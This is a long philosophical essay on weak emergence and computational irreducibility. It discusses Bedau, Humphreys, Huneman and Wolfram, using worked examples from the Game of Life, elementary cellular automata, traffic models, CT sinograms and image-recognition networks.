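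Bedau can reply, as Baker recognises, that a behaviour "derivable only by simulation" may also need other reasoning to derive it. Nobody could have given the final argument without first running the pattern to find out what it turns into. This reply saves the example but makes the definition less sharp, because even the argument about the block involves applying the rule once and noticing that nothing changes. If any amount of simulation were enough, the permanence of a block would be weakly emergent, which Bedau would not want. The important difference is the number of steps, one for the block and 1,103 for the R pentomino, which fits his later view that weak emergence comes in degrees.

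Baker also constructs a derivation without simulation: the starting pattern is an R pentomino, and R pentominoes have limited growth, so the pattern's growth is limited. The argument is valid, and anyone who has looked up how R pentominoes grow can use it. Bedau has a good reply, because his definition allows only micro facts as premises, and the second premise is not one. Using that premise is like the trick of listing "forms silver chloride when combined with chlorine" among the attributes of silver.

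### Does the history of the cells explain the gliders?

Bedau and Baker also disagree about whether a successful simulation explains its result. For Bedau, the combined history of the cells in a glider gun does explain the stream of gliders, though it omits something that the macro-level explanation includes. Baker thinks the history lets someone predict the gliders, at least in principle, but that only the macro-level account explains them. He compares the history to the computer-assisted proof of the four-colour theorem, according to which four colours are enough for any flat map. The proof checks well over a thousand cases, and many mathematicians find that it establishes the theorem without showing why it is true.

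Bedau's own description of simulations gives Baker some support. He concedes that they are full of accidental detail, can be too long for anyone to survey, and can hide simpler explanations. A printout of every cell at every step would record only what happened, so a reader could use it to answer few questions about what would have happened otherwise.

But someone who has the rule and the starting state can also delete a cell and run the pattern again, an intervention in Woodward's sense, to find out which cells the gliders depend on. They may also notice that after 46 steps the gun is back in its original state, with one extra glider on its way. This explains why the gliders are evenly spaced and keep coming, using only the rule and the cells. Baker's verdict also depends on his assumption that each phenomenon has a single best explanation. Without that assumption, the cells can explain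 why this glider appeared at this step, while the gun explains why the stream continues. Bedau's view is therefore more plausible, provided that the micro-level explanation includes the rule and not just the record of a run.

Baker also doubts that accidental and robust cases differ in kind. Everything in the Game of Life follows from the rule, so in one sense nothing in it is accidental. He adds that it is nearly circular to say that the same gliders would have appeared if the cells had been different, as long as they still formed a gun. One could equally say that the debris would have emitted its gliders in a different setting, as long as it was the same debris. This is a fair criticism of that claim, but it does not affect Bedau's other test, in which something destroys the first six gliders. The gun then makes more and the debris does not, and anyone can check this without first deciding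 what to call a gun.

### Patterns and noise

A different objection is that Bedau's definition lets in too much. These two grids could each be the later state of some automaton:

```
# . . # # . # .      . . . . . . . .
. # # . # . . #      . # # . . . . .
# # . . . # . #      . # # . . . . .
. . # . # # . .      . . . . . . . .
# . # # . . # .      . . . . . # . .
. # . . # . # #      . . . . . . # .
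# . . # . # . .      . . . . # # # .
. # # . # . # #      . . . . . . . .
```

The grid on the right contains a block and a glider, while the one on the left looks random. Bedau's definition counts both as weakly emergent if simulation is the only way to derive them from their starting states. Berenstain, in *Strengthening Weak Emergence* (2020), argues that a patternless state should not count, because it shows no organisation and gives us nothing to explain. On her definition, P is weakly emergent if and only if it is derivable only by simulation and is also algorithmically compressible. A state is compressible if some description shorter than a list of all its cells reproduces it exactly. "A block here and a glider there" does this for the grid on the right, but a truly random grid has no description shorter than the full list.

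Bedau had anticipated the complaint that his definition is too broad, and it did not trouble him. He wrote that weak emergence is the rule rather than the exception, and that scientists' task is to find the few cases that matter. Berenstain's condition is meant to build that selection into the definition.

It is less selective than one might expect. Her illustration is a 12-by-12 grid with 28 black cells, which takes 144 bits to list in full, one for each cell. She says that 29 bits are enough if one names only the black cells, but picking out a single cell among 144 already takes more than seven bits, and an efficient code for the whole grid would need about 107. That is still less than 144, but the code works just as well if the 28 black cells are scattered at random, because it exploits only the fact that most cells are white. Most cells in a typical Life pattern are dead, so even shapeless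 debris would pass.

The condition has a deeper problem if compressibility is measured, as Berenstain finally measures it, by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the state. The R pentomino looks disordered at step 500, but "start with the R pentomino and apply the rule 500 times" is a very short program. Thorén and Gerlee make the same point about the Mandelbrot set, an intricate mathematical figure that a few lines of code can draw. In a deterministic system, a later state can never be much less compressible than the starting state. The condition therefore excludes only noise that was present in some form from the start.

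Berenstain also borrows a stricter requirement from the philosophers James Ladyman and Don Ross, who hold that a real pattern must be projectible, meaning that it supports predictions about unobserved cases. This requirement serves her purpose better. Six evenly spaced gliders are easy to describe, and therefore compressible, whether they come from a gun or from debris, but only the gun's stream allows us to predict a seventh. With this requirement, her account nearly matches Bedau's distinction between robust and accidental cases.

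She uses the amended definition to argue, against Wilson, that weak emergence is more than epistemic. She says that a limit that holds for every possible reasoner reflects a fact about the world. For example, Cantor proved that the whole numbers cannot be paired off with the real numbers, so even a cleverer mathematician could not do it. The argument is reasonable for proven limits, but nobody has proved that the R pentomino has no short cut.

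Requiring a pattern at the macro level also invites a worry that Thorén and Gerlee raise about Bedau's original version. Patterns support generalisations, and a generalisation looks like the kind of short cut that the definition forbids. Bedau answers with a variant of the Game of Life in which a live cell survives only if exactly three neighbours are alive. He reports that every starting pattern in this variant soon collapses into a few small shapes that stay put or repeat, so anyone who knows this can predict that a new pattern will not grow forever. But people learned this by watching many runs, not by deriving it from the rule. Bedau therefore still counts the absence of growth as weakly emergent, even though it is easy to predict. If someone proved the generalisation from the rule alone, he would have to say that the absence of growth had never been weakly emergent.

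## Humphreys on the unpredictable and the inexplicable

Bedau defines weak emergence by the difficulty of deriving a system's behaviour without simulating it. The philosopher Paul Humphreys thought the cases people call emergent were too varied for a single definition, and he sorted them by what stops someone from deriving the whole's behaviour from its parts. The derivation may have no short cut, the person may lack the right concepts, or something new may have appeared that the earlier laws do not cover.

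### Three kinds of emergence

In *Computational and Conceptual Emergence* (2008), Humphreys calls these inferential, conceptual and ontological emergence. A consequence is inferentially emergent if nobody can deduce or predict it from the representation they started with. A phenomenon is conceptually emergent if people have to introduce a different way of representing it before they can understand it or describe it effectively. Ontological emergence does not depend on what anyone knows or which concepts they have. Each kind can be synchronic, relating a whole to its parts at one time, or diachronic, relating a later state to earlier ones. Humphreys's own writing supplies these examples:

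| | At one time (synchronic) | Over time (diachronic) |
|---|---|---|
| **Inferential** | Biological laws, if nobody can deduce them from physics | A pattern that a cellular automaton produces after many steps |
| **Conceptual** | The vocabulary of psychology, if nobody can define it in physical terms | The internal layers of an image-recognition network |
| **Ontological** | None, leaving consciousness aside | A muon that decays into other particles |

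Humphreys did not always separate the first two kinds. In his encyclopedia entry *Emergence* (2005), he grouped conceptual emergence with failures of prediction under epistemological emergence. The later separation is useful because someone who can calculate everything a system will do may still lack the concepts to explain why the system does it.

### New laws

In *1. Transformational Emergence*, Humphreys introduces his version of ontological emergence with the example of a mob. Normally rational people gather, affect one another and become violent. The psychology of calm individuals may not account for the group's violence, but the psychology of the people they have become plausibly does. He offers this only as an illustration, since neuroscience might one day cover both states with the same laws.

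His imaginary Checkers World, from *3. Two Types of Fundamentality*, is a purer case. At first it contains only black and white particles, which move diagonally forwards one cell at a time and annihilate each other by jumping, as in the board game. A black particle that reaches the far edge turns red, a white one turns blue, and both can then move backwards as well. The original laws specify when a particle changes colour but not what it does afterwards, so someone who knew those laws and every position up to the first change would still have to watch the new particles to learn how they behave.

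One reader objected that a complete account of the black particles must include what they turn into and how that behaves, so the whole history would follow from the original laws. Humphreys replied that one could attribute all this to the particles from the start as hidden dispositions, but the prediction would then rest on those dispositions rather than on any state the particles had shown. Grelling raised the same difficulty about silver chloride. Humphreys has the stronger argument if the question is what an observer could have known in advance.

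In Checkers World, people can neither predict a red particle's backward move from the original laws nor explain it afterward. Once they have learned the new laws by observation, they can do both. But David Yates (2018), in a critical notice of Humphreys's book, points out that something remains unexplained. Humphreys counts a transformation as ontologically emergent only if no deeper theory accounts for it, which is why he hesitates over mobs. If physics has nothing more fundamental than its current standard model, a muon's change into an electron and two neutrinos would qualify. We would then have to accept the change as a brute fact, which Yates thinks is no improvement on the older emergentism.

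### Prediction without a short cut

Weak emergence, which Humphreys classes as a computational form of inferential emergence, is quite different because all the laws are known from the start. In another 2008 paper, which Shores (2009) quotes at length in *Cellular Automata and Dynamic Emergence in Humphreys "Synchronic and Diachronic Emergence"*, Humphreys contrasts cellular automata with eclipses. Astronomers need hardly more calculation to predict an eclipse a century away than to predict next year's, but there may be no such shortcut for predicting an automaton.

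Since a simulation is a deduction, weak emergence counts as inferential emergence only if "cannot deduce" means "cannot deduce without going through the steps". Roy Wilson (2010), in *The Third Way of Agent-Based Social Simulation and a Computational Account of Emergence*, quotes a related point from the philosopher Philippe Huneman that step n + 1 is always predictable from step n, although a distant state is unpredictable from the rule and the starting state. Each step therefore has an explanation, even when nobody could have foreseen where the steps would lead.

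Wilson also tried to measure whether a result could be deduced without simulation. He used a simulated group of four people who gradually settle who defers to whom, and recorded each state as 16 letters, stored in 128 bits. A standard compression program reduced the starting record to 88 bits but expanded the record after six steps to 168 bits. Wilson concluded that the final state was incompressible and that anyone was unlikely to deduce it except by simulation. This does not follow, because the records use only three different letters, so two bits per letter would store any of them in 32 bits. The program's poor result probably reflects its fixed overhead on such short texts.

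Humphreys thought Bedau's definition should also require the emergent property to be non-random and different from any property of the starting state. He proposed this more than a decade before Berenstain asked for a compressible pattern. If an automaton goes from one random arrangement to another, each arrangement is unique in its details, but nothing new in kind has appeared. Humphreys admitted there is no sharp line between order and disorder, so his condition leaves many intermediate cases open.

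He also argued that emergence belongs to particular instances of a pattern, not to the pattern as a type. Suppose an automaton produces a bow-tie shape after many steps, and somebody rubber-stamps an identical shape onto paper. Only the automaton's bow tie is emergent. The two look the same, but the first is explained by the automaton's rule and earlier states, and the second by the shape of the stamp.

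### Flocks and traffic jams

Humphreys uses flocks of birds as a simple example of a pattern with no central organiser. In a common computer model, each bird steers away from neighbours that are too close, turns towards their average heading and moves towards their average position. One generally has to run the model to find out where the flock will be after a thousand updates and whether it will have split. Yet the three rules explain why the birds stay together and turn together. Without the heading rule, for example, they would no longer line up.

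Traffic jams, which Humphreys also discusses in his book, show this more exactly. Suppose that cars on a one-lane road all follow one rule: move one cell to the right if that cell is empty, and otherwise wait. Here # is a car:

```
start    # . # . # # # # . . . .
step 1   . # . # # # # . # . . .
step 2   . . # # # # . # . # . .
```

The block of four cars moves left by one cell per step, although no car ever moves left, because at each step the car at the front drives away and another joins at the back. After two steps, half the cars in the block have been replaced. Humphreys calls this kind of persistence transient autonomy, and his example is a ripple in a river that keeps its shape while new water flows through it.

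With a rule this simple, one can work out where the jam will go without stepping through the updates. In more realistic models, cars travel at several speeds and drivers occasionally brake at random. Even with a complete record of who braked and when, the practical way to find out where jams will form an hour later is to run the model. But jams still move backwards for the same reason as before. The explanation is no worse when prediction is harder, because it concerns how such jams behave, not where each one will be.

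This general distinction between the unpredictable and the inexplicable is reconstructed from several of Humphreys's works and is not his own formulation. The 2005 entry comes closest to it, listing "usually unpredictable on the basis of theory" and "often unexplainable" as separate features of emergent phenomena. Humphreys adds that his own fusion account, on which parts lose their identity in forming a new whole, allows emergent phenomena to be both predictable and explainable. In his book *Emergence* (2016), he places "Emergence as Unexplainability" among other approaches, apart from inferential emergence, and gives the relation between weak emergence and explanation its own section. However, the 2005 entry also describes epistemological emergence as the result of people's limited ability to predict, calculate, observe and explain, which does not separate prediction from explanation. The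 taxonomy therefore permits the distinction, but examples like the traffic jam are needed to establish it.

### When the concepts are missing

Conceptual emergence can cause the opposite problem, in which a derivation succeeds and an explanation is still missing. Humphreys's example, in the Brains Blog essay *4. Conceptual Emergence and Neural Networks*, is the raw data from a medical CT scanner. In a simple design, the scanner sends X-rays through the body along parallel lines, records how much each line absorbs, then turns slightly and repeats. The resulting plot of absorption against position and angle is called a sinogram. A small dense spot at coordinates (x, y) from the centre of rotation appears, when the scanner is at angle θ, at position

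s = x cos θ + y sin θ

A spot 3 cm to the right of the centre shows up at 3 cm when θ is 0°, at 0 cm when it is 90° and at −3 cm when it is 180°. The spot traces a wave as θ changes, and a whole body produces many overlapping waves. A calculation called the inverse Radon transform turns these waves into a picture of the body.

Humphreys describes such data with two distinctions. A representation is implicit if people must transform it to identify what it refers to, and explicit otherwise. It is transparent if people can scrutinise, interpret and understand it, and opaque otherwise. Egyptian hieroglyphs were explicit but opaque before the discovery of the Rosetta Stone. A sinogram is both implicit and opaque, and the transform makes it explicit and transparent. Opacity also depends on the reader. Humphreys had heard that expert radiographers can identify the content of some sinograms by eye.

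Suppose a patient is coughing because a tumour is pressing on an airway, and a doctor who has only the sinogram wants to know why. The data already contain information about the tumour, and a computer can derive any number of further values from them, but no single number in the sinogram stands for the tumour or the airway. To explain the cough in Woodward's sense, the doctor would have to ask what would happen if the tumour were smaller, and the doctor can't do that without some way to identify the tumour in the data.

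A new representation, such as the picture, can do more than make an existing explanation easier to grasp, because it can show which factors the explanation is about. The objection that the numbers already explain everything is partly right, since anyone can change a number and recompute the results. But most changes to individual numbers correspond to no possible change in the body, so those changes do not answer the doctor's question.

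In the 2005 entry, Humphreys cites the philosopher Paul Teller's view that a property of a whole is emergent if nobody can explicitly define it in terms of the parts' nonrelational properties. What people can define, and so whether they need a new concept, depends on the language or theory they use. Conceptual emergence is therefore relative, much as Hempel and Oppenheim thought all emergence was.

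### Reading an image-recognition network

The rest of Humphreys's essay is about convolutional neural networks, which classify images. The network slides small grids of weights, called filters, across an image. Each filter gives a high activation where the patch beneath it fits a certain pattern, and filters in the next layer do the same with the previous layer's activations. Humphreys thought these networks had many of the usual signs of emergence. Their layers resemble levels, and each layer has a new kind of representation and depends on the one before, yet seems autonomous. The networks' early successes were poorly understood because their internal representations were implicit and opaque.

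Researchers then found ways to make some of them readable. Humphreys cites 2013 work by Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus, who used a "deconvolutional" network to trace a layer's activations back to the pixels. According to Humphreys, this showed that the first layer represents edges, the next represents combinations of edges, and so on up to a layer that gives the correct label with high probability. He concluded that this compositional structure "undermines the original sense that emergent processes are occurring".

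Researchers had to introduce new concepts to understand the network, which fits the definition of conceptual emergence that Humphreys gives at the start of the same essay. The 2005 entry set a stricter standard, on which the new concepts must also be irreducible to the old ones. Edges and corners are reducible, because an edge is a line along which neighbouring pixels differ sharply, and a corner is two edges that meet. So the network meets only the looser standard. That standard matters more for explanation, because someone who had all the weights but no concept of an edge would struggle to say why the network confuses two objects with similar outlines, even though the concept can be defined in terms of pixels.

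Humphreys left open whether the readable representations are artefacts of the transformation that produces them. Deconvolution gives a specific reason to worry that they are. Many image networks keep only the strongest activation in each small region. To work backwards through that step, deconvolution uses a record of where the strongest activations were for one image, so some of the edges in the picture it produces may come from that image and not from anything the network learned. One check is to replace the trained weights with random ones. If the pictures still show neat edges, they are poor evidence about what training produced. The worry remains, since several different explanations can fit the same network.

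David Duffy, who commented on the essay, thought the representations were probably artefacts. He compared networks to standard statistical methods in which one can transform the data and then recover them perfectly. Humphreys answered that such methods are transparent and not candidates for emergence, but that deep networks are more complicated. He was unsure whether the parts of images that networks use combine as systematically as the meanings of words do. Hiding part of an object could make a network fail suddenly, whereas people are good at recognising partly hidden objects. He added that a failure of compositionality would not be enough to show emergence.

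Duffy also mentioned systems that generate pictures of faces and let users change a single high-level feature and see the new face. This intervention is better evidence than a readable picture of an activation because it shows what the feature does as well as what it looks like. Humphreys found it unsurprising that the internal representations of image-labelling networks line up with human concepts, since people supply the training labels. He was more interested in whether a network trained without labels could have internal representations that combine systematically and have a stable interpretation but match no existing human concept. Describing such a network would require new concepts in a much stronger sense than describing one that detects edges.

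### What is new about a pattern?

In the 2016 book, Humphreys requires an emergent entity to emerge from something else and to have at least some of three further features: novelty, autonomy and holism. Yates mainly objects that Humphreys applies the same criteria to ontological emergence and to patterns that are only inferentially emergent. One example of such a pattern is the spiral waves that can form in the Greenberg–Hastings model, a cellular automaton. The cells and their rules completely determine the waves, so nothing new has been added to the world. Humphreys nevertheless calls such patterns novel, and Yates asks what is novel about them beyond the fact that nobody can deduce them.

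Humphreys defines something as novel relative to a domain if it lies outside the domain's "closure", meaning everything one can reach from the domain by some specified relation. If the relation is deduction, a pattern that nobody can deduce is novel by definition. Calling a flock novel then means only that its behaviour is hard to derive, which doesn't affect an explanation in terms of the birds. This reading keeps unpredictability separate from inexplicability, but it makes the word "novel" redundant.

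If the relation is causal, a novel pattern has effects that the parts do not have. Yates thinks Humphreys's account of patterns is consistent with this, and he has argued elsewhere that some physical patterns have certain powers solely because they are those patterns. He also mentions iron, which becomes magnetic below a critical temperature when the tiny magnets inside it line up. They line up entirely through local interactions, yet the resulting magnet seems to be causally novel. On this reading, describing the parts one by one might leave out something that a full explanation needs, and the distinction between what we cannot predict from the parts and what we cannot explain from them would be much less secure.

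The 2008 amendment suggests a more modest reading, on which a pattern is novel if it is non-random and was absent from the starting state. The flock and the spiral waves count as novel on this reading. An eclipse can too, even though eclipses are easy to predict, since the sun, moon and earth need not have been aligned when the astronomer began calculating. Yates remarks in passing that it is not obvious why a pattern must be non-deducible to be novel, and on this reading it need not be.

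## How far computational irreducibility rules out prediction

In *A New Kind of Science* (2002), the physicist Stephen Wolfram calls a system computationally irreducible if predicting what it will do takes "almost as many steps of computation" as the system itself goes through. He thinks that most systems with complicated behaviour are like this, with no short cut like the one astronomers use to predict eclipses. He contrasts this with the point from chaos theory that prediction requires a system's complete starting state as well as its rules. Someone who had both would still need that much computation to predict an irreducible system.

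Much of Wolfram's evidence comes from elementary cellular automata. Each is a row of black or white cells, and a cell's next colour depends only on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can have eight colour combinations, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. This is rule 110, with # for black:

```
three cells          ###  ##.  #.#  #..  .##  .#.  ..#  ...
next middle cell      .    #    #    .    #    #    #    .
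```

If # is 1 and a dot is 0, the bottom line is 01101110, the binary form of 110. Wolfram sorted the rules into four classes. Class 1 rules settle into a steady state, and class 2 rules form repeating or nested patterns. Class 3 rules look random, and class 4 rules produce small structures that move and collide against a regular background. He conjectured from numerical experiments that most rules in classes 3 and 4 are irreducible.

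Random-looking behaviour is weak evidence of computational irreducibility. Under rule 90, a cell turns black exactly when its two neighbours differ, which is the XOR function. A random starting row keeps looking random. But after two steps, each cell's own starting value has entered the calculation twice and cancelled out, so the cell is the XOR of the starting cells two places to its left and right. By the same reasoning, after 1,024 steps each cell is the XOR of the two starting cells 1,024 places away, so a single operation predicts it. The evidence that rule 110 is irreducible is much stronger, because Matthew Cook proved that it can carry out any computation if it starts from the right row.

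### Emergence as a feature of processes

In *Emergence Made Ontological?* (2008), the philosopher Philippe Huneman uses irreducibility to argue that emergence does not depend on who is looking. He starts from Bedau's idea of behaviour that can be derived only by simulation, but applies the word "emergent" first to processes and only secondarily to their results. He imagines a row of alternating black and white cells in which every cell changes colour at each step, so the row at step n depends only on whether n is odd or even. In a simulation of how local customs spread, the same blinking pattern can appear after a long and complicated history. Only the second process is emergent, although the patterns look identical.

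Huneman relies on a result by Buss, Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis for some assurance that the short cuts are really missing. Suppose that many identical machines each display one of a few symbols. At every step, a central rule counts how many machines show each symbol and sends them all the same signal, 0 or 1. The signal determines which of two fixed tables the machines use to choose their next symbols. If the central rule mentions no particular symbol, as in "send 0 if all the symbols are equally common, and otherwise send 1", one can work out the state at time T in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's written length. Since a T of one million takes only seven digits to write, a method this fast has to skip most of the steps.

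If the central rule does mention particular symbols, the prediction problem is PSPACE-complete, so it is at least as hard as every problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Computer scientists generally expect no polynomial-time method for solving it. Huneman concludes that the boundary between emergent and other processes is as objective as a truth of mathematics and would exist even for someone with infinite cognitive abilities.

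The boundary is objective, but the result supports a weaker conclusion than Huneman draws. He assumes that P ≠ NP, a conjecture that was unproved when he wrote. He adds in a note that the difference would remain even if the conjecture were false, because NP is strictly contained in PSPACE, but that strict containment was also unproved. The result also concerns the hardest cases in a family of problems, so a particular set of machines with a particular starting state might still have a shortcut.

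### Three ways to count bacteria

The most detailed attack on this use of irreducibility comes from Tabatabaei Ghomi (2022), in *Setting the Demons Loose*. He begins with a single bacterium that divides in two, as do all its descendants in every generation, and asks how many there will be after n generations. For ten generations, one could:

- **Add the bacteria one by one.** Each existing bacterium adds one more, which takes 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 additions.
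- **Double the total in each generation.** This takes ten steps.
- **Use the formula 2ⁿ.** Repeated squaring gives 2¹⁰ in four multiplications: 2 × 2 = 4, 4 × 4 = 16, 16 × 2 = 32 and 32 × 32 = 1,024.

The gap widens quickly with the number of generations. For 1,000 generations, doubling takes 1,000 steps and the formula takes 14 multiplications, while the number of single additions would have 302 digits.

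Some readers of Wolfram have taken irreducibility to mean that no formula like 2ⁿ exists. Tabatabaei Ghomi points out that the lack of a formula would not rule out prediction. Someone who doubled the total each generation would still finish long before someone who added the bacteria one at a time, and so could predict the result. Irreducibility must therefore mean something stronger, and he considers three possibilities.

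### What irreducibility leaves open

Tabatabaei Ghomi thinks the halting problem comes closest to what Wolfram had in mind. Wolfram conjectures that every process that neither settles down nor repeats can carry out any computation, as rule 110 can. If so, the halting problem applies to all such processes, but as with the R pentomino, it doesn't rule out predicting particular cases. Different algorithms could each correctly predict whether a process will stop for a broad range of inputs.

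Recent work on Turing machines, which are simple idealised computers, shows that a process can have short cuts even when nobody knows whether it stops. According to a Russian news report, *ИИ Google DeepMind самостоятельно вывел и доказал математические закономерности* (2026), researchers at Google DeepMind and Cambridge built a system that studied 11 machines with six internal states and two symbols. It looked for repeating structures in simulations, guessed rules that cover many steps at once, and proved them in the proof checker Lean. These rules make it possible to skip long stretches of each machine's run, but nobody knows whether any of the 11 ever halts.

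Another reading defines irreducibility by how fast the work grows. Zwirn and Delahaye (2011), in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*, looked for a precise definition, which Zwirn developed in *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy* (2013). Roughly, a process is irreducible if no other method's work grows more slowly with n, and if every other method has to pass through close approximations of the same intermediate states. This is the clearest of the definitions, but growth rates describe what happens as n becomes very large. Tabatabaei Ghomi compares single additions with a version of the doubling method that does extra work in every generation. The doubling version is much faster in the long run, but single additions are quicker up to about ten generations. *Empirical Encounters with Computational Irreducibility and Unpredictability* (2011) raises another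 difficulty, that such measures compare many inputs, whereas Wolfram's question also makes sense for one run from one starting state.

As with the R pentomino, a fast computer can simulate an irreducible process faster than it happens. *Social Emergence and Unpredictability* (Lohse 2025) discusses Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, in which people move only if too many of their neighbours belong to the other group. Even when they tolerate a large majority of the other group, the neighbourhoods end up sharply divided. If a real town worked like the model, a simulation could forecast the division before it happened. Lohse argues that anyone who refuses to call this a prediction would also have to deny that most forecasts from models of complex systems are predictions.

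On the last reading, predicting an irreducible process is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. The standard example is the travelling salesman problem of finding the shortest round trip through n towns. For 100 towns there are about 5 × 10¹⁵⁵ possible trips. Tabatabaei Ghomi cites an estimate that a computer made of all the atoms in the universe would need 10⁶² centuries, but this can only apply to checking every trip. Mathematicians have found provably shortest trips through tens of thousands of towns by ruling out most of the alternatives in groups. NP-hardness therefore rules out even less prediction than he says. He argues that approximate solutions are often easy to find, and cites an experiment in which an amoeba found reasonable ones in a time that grew only in proportion to the number of towns.

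### Coarse-graining the 256 rules

People who want a prediction rarely need every detail. Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* (2006), therefore looked for simpler descriptions of all 256 elementary automata. They grouped the cells into blocks of N and, for every combination of three neighbouring blocks, worked out what the middle block becomes after N steps. Then they tried different ways of replacing each block with a single cell, for example a black cell for some patterns and a white cell for the rest. A replacement works if the colours assigned to three neighbouring blocks always determine the colour assigned to the middle block N steps later.

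Rule 146 is one of their best examples. A cell turns black if it and both its neighbours are black, or if exactly one of the three is black and it is not the middle one. The result looks random enough for class 3. Here are three steps from a solid stretch of nine black cells, with the blocks marked off:

```
start    ...|###|###|###|...
step 1   ..#|.##|###|##.|#..
step 2   .#.|..#|###|#..|.#.
step 3   #.#|.#.|###|.#.|#.#
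```

Each block of three cells can be replaced with one black cell if all three are black, and with one white cell otherwise. The starting row then becomes `.###.` and step 3 becomes `..#..`, which is what rule 128 produces in one step. Under rule 128 a cell stays black only if both neighbours are black too, so solid stretches shrink from both ends at a constant rate. The match with rule 128 holds for every starting row, because under rule 146 three black cells in a row can come only from five in a row one step earlier. Predicting how long a solid stretch will last doesn't require tracking the pattern around it.

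Israeli and Goldenfeld found a replacement that worked for 240 of the 256 rules. The other 16 were rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and their versions with left and right or black and white swapped. The search was limited because even blocks of four cells allow 65,534 ways to choose which patterns become black and which become white. They suspect that with more computing power they would have found replacements for these rules too.

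The 240 rules did not all become predictable. Rule 90 turns into itself, for example, and many others turn into automata with more than two colours and no obvious short cut. Rule 110 was the only elementary rule for which anyone had proved that no algorithm can answer every question about its long-term behaviour, and the results for it were modest. With blocks of six, Israeli and Goldenfeld could merge only two of the 64 block patterns. With blocks of 12, they could eliminate 1,131 of 4,096, which saves some computation but leaves the behaviour as complicated as before.

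Israeli and Goldenfeld also reduced rule 110 to rule 0, under which every cell is white after one step. Their first report, *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, explains that this works because rule 110 never produces the sequence white, black, white, black, white. One can check this by applying the rule to all 128 possible rows of seven cells. If a block of five cells counts as black only when it has that pattern, every block is white after the first step. This is a correct prediction about a system that can carry out any computation, but Israeli and Goldenfeld call it trivial.

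Tabatabaei Ghomi goes too far in citing this reduction as evidence that irreducibility disappears in a coarse-grained view "no matter how we define" it. The experiment shows that an irreducible automaton can have some predictable features, but these may not be the ones people care about. For example, whether the R pentomino ever stops growing is a very coarse, yes-or-no question, yet nobody knows how to answer it without a long simulation. *Mastering Uncertainty* (2025) similarly overstates its case when it attributes irreducibility to people's failure to find the relevant variables, using the ideal gas law as its example. The law relates a gas's pressure to its volume and temperature, but it doesn't help anyone follow a single molecule. *Governing the Rule Space* (2026) is more careful, and treats predictability as relative to a chosen property, state, context and period of time.

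### Scoring a forecast

Prediction also comes in degrees of accuracy and confidence. Tabatabaei Ghomi illustrates this with the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier introduced for weather forecasts in 1950. For each day, one takes the probability that the forecaster gave to each outcome, subtracts 1 if the outcome happened and 0 if it did not, and squares the result. The score is the sum over the outcomes, averaged over the days:

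B = (1/n) Σᵢ Σⱼ (pᵢⱼ − Eᵢⱼ)²

Here pᵢⱼ is the probability given to outcome j on day i, and Eᵢⱼ is 1 or 0. A perfect score is 0 and the worst is 2. His four imaginary forecasters each predict ten days, all of which turn out to be rainy:

| Forecaster | Forecasts | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Archangel | 100% chance of rain every day | 0 |
| Cautious | 60% chance of rain on six days, 60% chance of sun on four | 0.48 |
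| Bold | 90% chance of rain on six days, 90% chance of sun on four | 0.66 |
| Demon | 100% chance of sun every day | 2 |

On a day when Cautious leans towards rain, the score is (0.6 − 1)² + (0.4 − 0)² = 0.32. On a day when it leans towards sun, the score is 0.72. Six days of the first kind and four of the second average 0.48. Bold gets the same days right but scores worse because it is overconfident. Someone who said "50% chance of rain" every day would score 0.5, which is only slightly worse than Cautious and better than Bold.

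Other scores could be higher for forecasts that look further ahead or cover more places. Tabatabaei Ghomi argues that even the best scientific predictions are imperfect on some such scale, and people still call the phenomena predictable. Irreducibility rules out only predictions that cover all cases, reach indefinitely far into the future or have perfect precision.

### Is everything emergent?

Tabatabaei Ghomi then presents a dilemma for anyone who defines emergence by irreducibility. If a phenomenon is emergent whenever nobody can predict it perfectly without simulation, then every natural phenomenon is emergent, because nobody predicts any real system perfectly, and the word marks no distinction. If imperfect predictions count, an irreducible process may be predictable after all, and whether its outcome is emergent depends on how much precision somebody asks for. Emergence would then no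 longer be a fact about the process itself, as Huneman wanted.

Huneman had already answered a similar dilemma from Joshua Epstein, who argued that in agent-based models either nothing is emergent, because everything follows from the agents' rules, or everything is, because the rules generate every outcome. Huneman replied that "follows from" has two meanings. Every later state follows from the rules in the sense that running them produces it, but only some states can also be derived without running them. The blinking row can be derived this way. As far as anyone knows, many simulated traffic jams and changing fashions cannot, so only some outcomes count as emergent.

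This reply also weakens the claim that a demand for perfection would make everything emergent. Predictions of a real pendulum are imperfect because of friction and measurement errors, not because physicists lack a short cut. Bedau's definition assumes that the person making the derivation has all the micro facts. Someone with those facts can find the position of an ideal pendulum at any time from x(t) = A cos ωt, where A is the size of the swing and ω its rate. Nobody has a comparable formula for the ball in a pinball machine. The two therefore differ even under the strictest standard, although the difference may have little effect on how well anyone predicts real pendulums and real pinball.

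The other half of the dilemma is harder to avoid. Bedau and Huneman could say that emergence comes in degrees, and Paul Hovda proposed measuring it by the amount of computation a derivation needs. But as Hovda admitted, that amount depends on the formal language and on what counts as a step. Israeli and Goldenfeld's experiment suggests a partial answer. They found that the automaton determines which coarse descriptions work, while people choose among those according to their interests. Once someone has chosen a property, a precision and a length of time, whether a shortcut exists is a mathematical question. This makes emergence relative, as Hempel and Oppenheim thought, but not arbitrary.

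*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) defines emergence for observers with limited computing power, so whether something is emergent depends on the observer by definition. Someone with unlimited power could predict the Game of Life by applying its rule, without knowing what a glider is. Someone without enough power to run the game has to learn about its larger patterns, and so may have to learn more than the unlimited observer. The paper offers experiments with elementary automata as evidence, but does not prove that the Game of Life meets its definition. Huneman would object that this makes emergence depend on cognitive abilities, but the definition does fit actual scientists, whose computing power is always limited.

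### A formula that does not help

A short cut is not enough for prediction either. Take a number x between 0 and 1 and repeatedly replace it with 4x(1 − x). Starting from 0.3, this gives 0.84, then 0.5376, then about 0.9943, and for almost every starting value the sequence never settles down. Yet it has an exact formula. Write the starting value as sin²θ. Then

4 sin²θ (1 − sin²θ) = 4 sin²θ cos²θ = sin²(2θ)

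so each step simply doubles the angle, and after n steps the value is sin²(2ⁿθ). One can jump straight to step 1,000 without working out the 999 values before it.

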